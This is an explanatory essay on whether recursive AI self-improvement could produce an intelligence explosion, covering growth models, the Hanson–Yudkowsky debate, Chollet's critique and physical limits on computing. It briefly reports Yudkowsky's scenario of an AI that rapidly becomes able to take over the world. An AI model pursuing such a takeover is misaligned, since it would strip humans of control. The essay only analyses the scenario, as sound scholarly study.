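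The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, by 35 percent a year according to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), or a doubling about every two years. If better computers had made chip design easier overall, each doubling should have taken less research than the last. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that a doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* expresses the same finding as a fall in research productivity of 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the number of researchers needed rises 18-fold in about 43 years. Transistor counts double about 21 times in that period, so each doubling needs about 14 percent more research than the one before.

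Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so money that companies spent on computers also counts as research effort. The estimate depends on which companies' spending they include, because chip firms work on more than density. Even so, an 18-fold change is too large for these choices alone to explain.

The loop may still have helped. Design software made engineers more productive while the problems became harder, and the figures show only the net result. Without the software, the doublings would presumably have cost more or stopped much earlier. The steady pace was also partly deliberate, because chipmakers and their suppliers published joint plans for the coming years and then spent whatever they needed to keep up with them.

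That could not continue indefinitely. *Eroom's law strikes again* attributes a large part of the recent slowdown in the growth of computing power to the rising cost of research. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards.) In *The end of Moore's Law?*, Kressel agrees that transistors are reaching the physical limits of shrinking, but thinks it is premature to fear that computing systems will stop getting more powerful.

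### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's general answer to limits of this kind is his law of accelerating returns, under which evolution and technology both use the products of one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives faster than the last. A single technology may follow an S-curve and stop improving, but he argues that another is ready to replace it by then. He counts five successive technologies in computing: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On his chart, the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars could buy grows slightly faster than exponentially across all five.

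Twentieth-century computing supports Kurzweil, and so to some extent does machining, where diamond lathes and ion beams took over from ordinary cutting. But a replacement is not guaranteed. Jet engines replaced propellers on long routes around 1960, and airliners have flown at about the same speed since, apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival, which had no successor. Kurzweil's law describes technologies that were replaced in time, but it gives no way to predict which ones will be.

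His wider claim, that all of history is accelerating, relies on lists of milestones such as the first cells, the first stone tools and the invention of printing. He plots how long ago each event happened against the gap before the next one, using scales on which each step is ten times the last. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

The objection is that people select the milestones, and they remember recent events in more detail than remote ones. Suppose someone picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then 90 percent of the age of the earlier event, so a plot of gap against age is a straight line, whatever the events are. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have seen history appear to speed up towards 1900.

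To answer the charge that he chose events to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted 15 lists that other people had drawn up, including one based on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. This answers the charge, but it does not remove a bias that the compilers probably shared. Milestones are also hard to count, since the same list might have a single entry for all fish and separate entries for the telephone and the radio. Technology may well have accelerated over the very long run, but these charts are poor evidence for it.

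### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Engelbart

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about such precedents on the blog Overcoming Bias. Haggstrom (2013) summarises the scenario that Yudkowsky defended: an intelligence explosion that within perhaps weeks or even hours produces an AI able to take over the world. The exchange later became a 730-page e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.)

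Hanson thought that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow much faster, as farming and industry had each done before, but he doubted that one small group could race ahead of everyone else. To test the idea, he imagined a company called UberTool, whose staff would improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them further, and soon be able to take over the world. He asked when anyone should believe such a plan.

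History offered a real example. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to help people solve hard problems, including the problem of making better computer tools. Engelbart called this bootstrapping. In his description, a first research project takes its knowledge and tools from the outside world, and its results then help the people who work on the next set of tools. Hanson, in *Friendly Teams*, credits Engelbart's team with pioneering graphical interfaces and with showing the world the mouse, videoconferencing, email and the web in 1968. (The web itself came two decades later, but the team did demonstrate documents with links between them.)

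Hanson thought this was close to an ideal case for UberTool. Engelbart had chosen perhaps the most powerful invention of the century, understood years before others what the tools would look like, and had a skilled team. Yet the team did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Its funding shrank in the 1970s, several members left for Xerox's research centre, and the ideas reached the public through other firms' products.

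In the collected debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about what went wrong. In his reply, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky argued that the mouse made people more productive, but not much more productive at inventing the next mouse. For example, if better screens and editors halve the time a team spends on writing and drawing, and those tasks take up a fifth of the work of inventing a new tool, the team saves only a tenth of its time. The next round saves less, and the team members' ability to think stays the same.

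This explains well why Engelbart's loop was weak, but it doesn't answer Hanson's other point. The tools did help people make better tools, and engineers now design computers on machines with windows and mice. But the whole industry shared that gain, because ideas leak and staff change jobs. To keep such a gain to itself, an AI company would have to be much better than Engelbart's team at holding on to its ideas and staff.

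According to a summary of Yudkowsky's post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he also made the more general claim that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or explode when applied to itself, and is extremely unlikely to progress at a human pace. The arithmetic of a chain reaction makes this idea appealing. Suppose each improvement leads to k times as much improvement in the next round. If k is below 1, the gains shrink towards a limit, as McDermott warned Chalmers. If k is 1.1, the gain after a hundred rounds is nearly 14,000 times as large as the first. Steady progress requires k to stay very close to 1, which looks like an unlikely coincidence.

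Steady progress is less of a coincidence if someone is adjusting the process. When chip density became harder to double, companies hired more researchers and kept to their schedule, so for decades progress neither flatlined nor exploded. The value of k can also fall as the easy improvements run out, so a process that starts explosively may slow down by itself. Yudkowsky's dichotomy applies best to a closed system that nobody controls and in which k hardly changes. He would have to show that an AI improving itself is such a system.

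The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), doubted that superintelligence would come at all, but sided with Hanson that if it did, it would arrive gradually and in many places. He said that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. That is fair advice, but in 2013 nobody had yet observed a machine that could do its designers' work.

### Chollet's claim and the people in the loop

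François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, drew almost the opposite lesson from history to Kurzweil's. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, an essay of November 2017, he argued that self-improving systems are common and that none of them explodes. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, an empire uses its army to acquire a larger army, and an investor's money earns more money. Sooner or later something else holds each of them back, so progress is linear or follows an S-curve. In the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he gives the reason as bottlenecks: when people improve one part of a system, another part starts to hold it up. (The investor is an odd choice of example, since compound interest is the standard case of exponential growth.)

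Chollet's main example is science. Scientists use what they discover to make better instruments and methods, and society has put exponentially more resources into research. Yet Chollet thought physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. New scientists need longer training than their predecessors and end up in narrower fields, which offsets much of what they gain from better tools.

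Comparing half-centuries of physics is largely a matter of taste, as is Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother. The choice of units also matters. Chip density grew exponentially if one counts transistors but linearly if one counts doublings, so Kurzweil and Chollet could both cite the same chart as support. Deciding between them requires knowing how much a doubling is worth, which depends on what people want the chips for.

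In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, a self-improving system whose output has grown exponentially for a long time because people keep finding ways round bottlenecks. Its growth refutes the claim that such systems make only linear progress. But exponential growth at a steady rate is not an explosion. In the United States, output per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for more than a century, despite all the new technology introduced in that time.

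Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed people and their institutions. Human brains do not get bigger as knowledge grows, every child has to start from nothing, and talking is a slow way to share knowledge. A machine could copy its knowledge directly to its successor. He cited a chess match in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of players who discussed each move online, which suggests that adding people is an inefficient way to add intelligence.

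Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to use today's computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. That would be possible only if no more than about 2 percent of the present work is spent waiting for things that do not speed up. He acknowledged that the researchers would choose smaller experiments to wait less, but he offered no evidence that they could reduce the waiting that much.

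Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but thought its argument was poor. Among other things, he objected to inferring "recursively self-improving intelligence is impossible" from "humans do not recursively improve themselves". The historical argument has the same central weakness as Thorstad's drug example. In machining, chip design and science, people did the thinking, and the tools hardly changed people's ability to think.

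Removing people from the process is not enough to keep a technology speeding up. A compiler can rebuild itself without any human thought, yet it stops improving after one round. The machine also has to be able to find the next improvement. Even then, improvements might get harder to find as quickly as they did in chip design.

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in 2017. It started with only the rules, and within three days of playing against itself it was better than any human. Overtaking centuries of human effort was impressive, but its makers at DeepMind designed the learning method and the program never changed it. Yudkowsky did not count it as a self-improving AI either. The rules of Go also settle who has won as soon as a game ends, so the program could play millions of games in those three days. A chip designer, by contrast, may wait months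 for a factory to make a new chip before finding out whether it works.

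## What growth would reach a mathematical singularity?

The usual growth models ignore the difference in speed between a Go program's loop and a chip designer's, and treat improvement as one smooth process. Let A be the ability of some technology, on any scale. The standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r determines how strongly A affects its own growth.

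If r is 0, A has no effect on its own growth and rises in a straight line. If r is negative, each gain slows the next, and A falls behind a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of its growth, which makes the growth exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, returns diminish, and A grows faster than a straight line but eventually falls behind any exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed of its growth, and A passes every finite value before a definite date. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that date, which is the mathematical singularity.

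This happens because the doublings get shorter. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. When r is 1.5, each takes about 71 percent as long, and the total time is still finite. The table shows how many years A takes to reach various levels if it starts at 1 and k is 1.

| r | A = 10 | A = 1,000 | A = 1,000,000 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
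| 0 | 9 | 999 | 999,999 | never |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.94 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

With these starting values, the singularity comes after 1/(r − 1) years. An exponent of 1.01 therefore delays it to year 100 but does not prevent it, as the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) pointed out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*.

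The best-known curve of this kind is a hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to the history of world population in 1960. It reached infinity on 13 November 2026. To explain the pattern, the economist Michael Kremer later proposed that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to the population, which makes r equal to 2. But Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that population has not fitted the curve since 1970. Parents began to have fewer children and to invest more in each, and the world now has a little over 8 billion people.

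Some economists reject any equation that produces infinite knowledge because they consider that result absurd. Sandberg objects that a model can be useful without holding forever. Physicists still use Newton's theory of gravity, although it gives infinite forces at zero distance. Kremer's explanation is a good example, since it fits a very long stretch of history and then fails.

### Where r comes from

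The models that economists now apply to AI start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to double its output. The exponent β is greater than 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's pond.

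If the number of researchers stays constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so technology cannot sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially because the number of researchers has too, much as chipmakers hired more and more people to keep to their schedule.

AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step with a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which A is the efficiency of AI software. The amount of research labour is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

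dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = (δC^λ) A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power grows slowly enough to treat as fixed, the part in brackets is a constant, and the equation is the one at the start of this section with

r = 1 + λ − β.

So r is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, for example, the model has a singularity when β is 0.4 (r = 1.3) but not when β is 0.9 (r = 0.8). Economists have to estimate both λ and β from data.

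Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because better software lets the same computers run more researchers without making any of them cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on raising its intelligence. That is reasonable as long as AI can do all the research. The model also assumes that the researchers need computers only to think with, although in practice their experiments would use some of the same computers.

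### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Jones's kind of model, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a result of writing the growth rate as a power of A. He replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function, f(A), and adds up the time needed for each small rise. At speed f(A), a rise of dA takes dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is

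t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

If this total is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay positive as A rises, because A cannot rise past a level where growth stops. The test is an old one in mathematics, called Osgood's criterion. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies it to AI.

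The function A log A fails the test although it grows faster than A. Let B be the natural logarithm of A. B rises at a speed of f(A)/A, which is log A, or B itself. B therefore grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A is about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it is finite on every date. If f(A) is A(log A)² instead, B rises at a speed of B², and A reaches infinity from the same starting value in a little over five months.

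Moravec had found this boundary in 2003. He then multiplied A log A by log log A and got a triple exponential, which is still finite. Each further logarithmic factor adds another exponential without producing a singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 does produce one.

Kurzweil, who expected growth rates to stay finite, preferred the version without a singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he acknowledged that any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, but found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He proposed that knowledge, W, grows at a rate of W + W log W. He justified the logarithm by arguing that a network such as the internet becomes only slightly more valuable to each user when the number of users doubles.

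Kurzweil also derived a double exponential in another way, by assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg asks why better knowledge would not increase the spending. If it did, even slightly, the exponent on W would rise above 1 and the singularity would return. Kurzweil's finite result therefore depends on cutting a feedback loop that his own law of accelerating returns includes. (The law says that more effective technologies attract more resources.)

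Ord makes a similar case for A log A. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one gains a little from the others' work, output per researcher might rise with the logarithm of their number. He concedes that the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that a little duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas would push growth out of it.

### Solomonoff's doublings

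Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, published the first such model in 1985. In the simplified version that Ord uses, computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems that run on them take over the work of designing the next ones. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, and in years the total is

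2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4.

The speed would be infinite after four years. The twentieth doubling would have to take about two minutes, and the thirtieth about a ninth of a second. In that ninth of a second, the designers would have to design a new computer, have a factory build it, and move onto it.

Solomonoff's own calculation, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is more gradual. It begins when machines have roughly human ability in fields such as computer science, and the cost of computing halves every four years. Let c be the size of the community of computer scientists, counting both people and machines, and set it to 1 at the start. Money buys machines, which enlarge the community, and a larger community lowers the cost of computing faster. Combining the two effects gives

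dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2,

where a is 0.173 and R is the rate of spending. When c is large, the c² term dominates, so r is again 2. If R is 1, the money spent in a year would, at the starting price, buy machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and at a hundredth, about 21. Such a large cut delays the singularity less than fivefold, because people continue to make computing cheaper in the meantime.

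Solomonoff did not expect an infinite number of computer scientists. He wrote that infinities like this usually show where equations stop being valid, and he thought the weak assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had required new inventions such as the transistor, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold within about 11 years of the starting point.

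In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec examined how strongly computer speed must depend on knowledge for growth to reach a singularity. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, which produces a singularity, but he called this assumption "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Growth still reaches a singularity if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, but it is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge itself.

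The same boundary appears if one counts generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years, and the nth works n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. A million generations take about 29 years, and only a finite number are complete by any given date.

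In a message quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson 1999), the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. This is a good objection to Moravec's first equation, but a model can still produce a singularity after losing much of its efficiency. Finney would have needed to show that the losses are large enough to bring growth below the boundary for a singularity.

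### Generation time

In a smooth equation, every improvement helps with the next one immediately, but real loops have a delay. If the howling microphone from the first section is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes nearly a tenth of a second to cross the gap, and the volume rises in steps. That delay is too short to matter, but training a new AI model can take months.

Suppose a machine's ability rises once a year by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. The smooth equation with r equal to 2 reaches infinity after one year, when the yearly version has only reached 2. The yearly version never reaches infinity, whatever rule sets the size of the steps, because only finitely many steps come before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

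Ord therefore lets the generation time vary. He writes Tₙ for the time taken by the nth trip round the loop, and proves that there is a mathematical singularity if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
- A eventually passes every finite level.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can complete infinitely many steps. A singularity requires both conditions. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and they cannot make A infinite. If A has a ceiling, it stays finite however many generations there are. When both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and A passes any given level before that date.

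Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies A by 2^A, which is very rapid growth, but the generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years. This process reaches a singularity after about 100.6 years.

The second example also shows that a mathematical singularity can mean little in practice. One year before the end, after about 10²⁰⁰ generations, A has risen by only about 461. A single generation then lasts 10⁻²⁰² years, far shorter than any physical event. People would notice the size of A on particular dates, and by that measure the yearly machine, which has no singularity, is far more explosive.

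The theorem also adds to the argument about Chalmers by showing that gains of 10/n points can produce a singularity, while gains that halve from one machine to the next cannot, however short the generations become.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each generation takes a year, and A doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months and then to three months, but A stays finite. It would have doubled three times after two years and 1,023 times after ten. To reach infinity after two years, each doubling would have to take half as long as the one before. People would also have a year to test each machine before its successor arrived, even if the successor was enormously more capable.

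### The choice of scale

None of these models specifies what A should be. A chess program that gains the same number of Elo rating points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and neither scale is obviously the natural one.

The value of r changes with the scale too. If the odds grow at a constant percentage rate, r is 1 for the odds and 0 for the rating. But Ord shows that switching between a quantity and its logarithm cannot create or remove a singularity. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm also goes to infinity on that date, but less steeply. People can therefore disagree about whether progress in chess is exponential and still agree about whether it is heading for a mathematical singularity.

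That agreement ends when only one of the scales has an upper limit. Suppose a machine makes mistakes in 8 percent of its tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Error rate | Average number of tasks per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 4% | 25 |
| 6 | 2% | 50 |
| 7 | 1% | 100 |
| 8 | 0% | infinite |

The right-hand column follows the same kind of hyperbola as von Foerster's population curve. It reaches infinity in the eighth year, when the machine stops making mistakes on these tasks. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the original equations gave an infinity that physicists later removed by changing coordinates.

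Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon, a measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. If the time horizon went to infinity, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, however long the job, but it might still be bad at, say, learning from few examples or having original ideas. Ord also doubts that a rising time horizon would shorten the generation time very much, because it measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works.

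### When the generation time has a floor

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In AI, improvement loops have very different lengths. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But a model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold should soon run out of useful changes, as a compiler does when it recompiles itself.

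This last claim is a judgement about engineering, and the theorem does not depend on it. A fast loop could in principle keep finding improvements, but it would have to do so without a new model, new chips or slow experiments, and Ord has good reason to doubt that it could get very far.

Solomonoff's example changes a great deal if each doubling has even a modest minimum time. Suppose the first doubling still takes 24 months, but three of those are for building the new chips, and only the other 21 shrink as the designers speed up. The table gives the total months needed for each number of doublings.

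| Doublings | Speed | Months, if everything shrinks | Months, if building takes three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 45.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 55.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 72 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | just under 48 | 102 |

On the day the original version reaches infinity, the version with a factory has doubled three times. It then settles into doubling about every three months.

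Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through similar phases. At first people do the research, and growth is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time gets close to its floor, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. In the example, computers go from getting about 1.4 times as fast each year to 16 times as fast. Finally the gains themselves shrink and ability levels off. The simplest equation for the last two phases is

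dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where K is the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while A is small, slows to half its original percentage rate when A is half of K, and stops at K.

Ord's phases are based on the assumption that each generation raises A by about the same percentage until A nears the ceiling. If ideas get harder to find before then, growth in the machine-speed phase could be slower than exponential, or the phase could hardly happen at all. The ceiling might also be far below any limit that physics imposes. It could come from the type of hardware, the learning method, or a lack of data about some part of the world.

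Growth that never reaches a singularity can still be too fast to manage, even if AI only makes research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve.

### What a finite record can show

In the first three rows of the last table, the two columns differ by less than 10 percent, although one leads to infinity and the other does not. Measurements of a real technology would be too rough to distinguish them. Even perfect measurements of its speed so far would not show whether the total time is finite, because that also depends on future growth.

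Jafari and colleagues propose a test that measures how the speed of improvement changes as ability rises, which amounts to estimating r from records. They are right that an r that stays above 1 leads to a singularity. But records cover only the levels of A reached so far, and r can fall afterwards, as it did for world population.

A rising growth rate is not enough to produce a mathematical singularity either. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite.

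Close to the boundary, growth that reaches infinity is almost impossible to tell apart from growth that doesn't. Suppose two technologies both start out growing at 100 percent a year, one with an r of 0.98 and the other with an r of 1.02. By the time each has become a thousand times better, the first is growing at 87 percent a year and the second at 115 percent. Only the second will ever reach infinity, in its fiftieth year. Few measures of AI are precise enough to detect that difference, and changing the measurement scale could reverse it.

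Long records don't settle whether growth has been hyperbolic. Kremer's hyperbola covers about a million years of human history. But according to Sandberg, Hanson fitted two million years of world economic growth with three exponentials, and a hyperbola fitted his data less well. The exponentials represent hunting, farming and industry, with output doubling every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. If Hanson is right, history consists of a few long periods of steady growth with rapid changes between them, which look like a single accelerating curve only when the detail is ignored.

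A finite record can show whether growth has been super-exponential so far on a particular scale, and whether r has been rising or falling. Ord treats an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as some evidence against one. He also wants AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, which could show which steps are still getting shorter. If every generation needs a step that takes at least a month, a singularity is impossible until someone finds a way around that step.

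## How much room do the laws of physics leave?

The last equation for growth had a ceiling, K, but gave no value for it. Physics limits how little energy a computer can use, how fast it can run, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. These limits don't give a ceiling for intelligence, because nobody knows how to measure intelligence in physical units.

### The cost of erasing a bit

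A computer erases a bit when it resets it to 0 without keeping any record of whether it was 0 or 1. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that every erasure releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, or 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would pay for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

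The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that resetting a bit can produce heat because the basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. If a bit ends up as 0 whatever it was before, the difference between its possible earlier values must remain somewhere else, either in another part of the computer or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

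Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so its output doesn't always determine its input. A NOT gate loses no information, so there is no minimum energy it must dissipate. Von Neumann had wrongly guessed that every logical step must dissipate at least kT ln 2.

In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any calculation can avoid erasing bits. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its original state. This takes about twice as many steps and a lot of extra memory. Even a reversible computer needs some energy, because noise flips bits and correcting them means erasing the errors.

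Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but it usually saves no energy overall. At 3 kelvins, the minimum is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator, however, would use all the energy saved to pump the heat into a warm room. Cooling helps only where the surroundings are already cold, such as in deep space.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) reports that real devices use much more energy than Landauer's minimum, although a few recent experiments have tried to reach it. One reason is reliability. A memory cell holds its bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion gets over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. With a barrier of kT ln 2, that probability is one half, which makes the cell useless. A barrier of 40kT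 reduces it to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but that barrier is 58 times Landauer's minimum, and present chips lose that energy as heat every time they switch.

### Speed, memory and distance

A computer also needs energy to run fast, even if it wastes none of it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least

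t = h/4E

to change into a completely distinct state, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). A system that flips between two states can reach this speed. One that runs through a long series of different states can manage only half of it, so an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ steps a second. The computer has to contain this joule but doesn't use it up.

According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum logic gates can reach the limit if we count only the energy used to apply them. Ordinary electronics falls far short because each gate moves millions of electrons, and biological information processing is also generally much slower than the limit.

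The proof covers changes of physical state, and applying it as a limit on computing requires a further assumption. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer whose successive states overlap so much that it passes through only about three completely distinct ones, however many logical steps it performs. The ratio of its speed to its energy grows in proportion to the number of steps. He concluded that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that a limit also requires a maximum density of information and a maximum signal speed. His design is still subject to both constraints, because its clock needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so a longer calculation needs a larger machine. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts his point.

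The limit on density comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who proposed it in 1981. In bits, the most information that a sphere of radius R and total energy E can hold is

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2),

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h/2π. He got it by imagining an object dropped into a black hole. The object's entropy, or disorder, disappears from view while the hole grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy. Unless the object's entropy has a limit, total entropy could fall, which would break the second law of thermodynamics.

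The bound applies only to isolated systems with weak gravity, and the energy must include everything in the system. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (2004), Bekenstein examined several supposed counterexamples. In one, adding thin metal shells inside a sphere creates any number of places to put a particle of light, with hardly any increase in the light's energy. He replied that the shells' mass must be counted too, which raises the limit far above the information in the light. Physicists still state the bound in different ways. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes a version by Horacio Casini as proven and widely accepted, but notes that it doesn't fully match Bekenstein's idea of a limit set by size and energy.

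No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a building 300 metres wide. A chip running at 1.83 billion cycles a second goes through 1,830 cycles in that time. Large computers therefore do best on work they can split into parts, and gain much less when each step has to wait for the one before.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

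Lloyd combined these limits in an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Multiplying by 4/h gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. (He used the rate for flipping between two states. The rate for long sequences would halve the figure, which hardly matters at this scale.)

Lloyd calculated how much information the laptop could hold if all its energy were light, and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Bekenstein's formula allows about 10⁴² bits for the same mass and volume, so it is a very loose limit. Each bit could change about 10¹⁹ times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop, and each bit could change almost ten billion times in that time, so the parts would have to work almost independently.

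Compressing the machine would shorten the delay, but only until it becomes a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ metres, could store 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Physicists don't yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether it could compute anything.

No one could build the ultimate laptop, because nearly all the energy in ordinary matter is in the mass of its particles. To use that energy, the laptop would have to become a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd remarks that "packaging issues alone" make this unlikely. Correcting errors would be just as hard, because the laptop could remove them only by radiating heat. It could therefore tolerate at most one error in ten billion operations, and even then 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun emits.

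Lloyd also considered a machine made of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ nuclei, so at 10¹⁵ operations per bit each second, the machine would perform about 10⁴⁰ in total. That is about 50 billion times slower than the ultimate laptop but still far faster than any existing computer. Getting data in and out would be a problem. At a trillion bits a second, reading just 10²³ bits one after another would take about 3,000 years.

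### An AI chip on the same scale

Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 and bought in very large numbers by AI companies, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chip and its board weigh about a kilogram, its speed would have to double 119 times to match that of Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop. At one doubling every two years, that would take almost 240 years.

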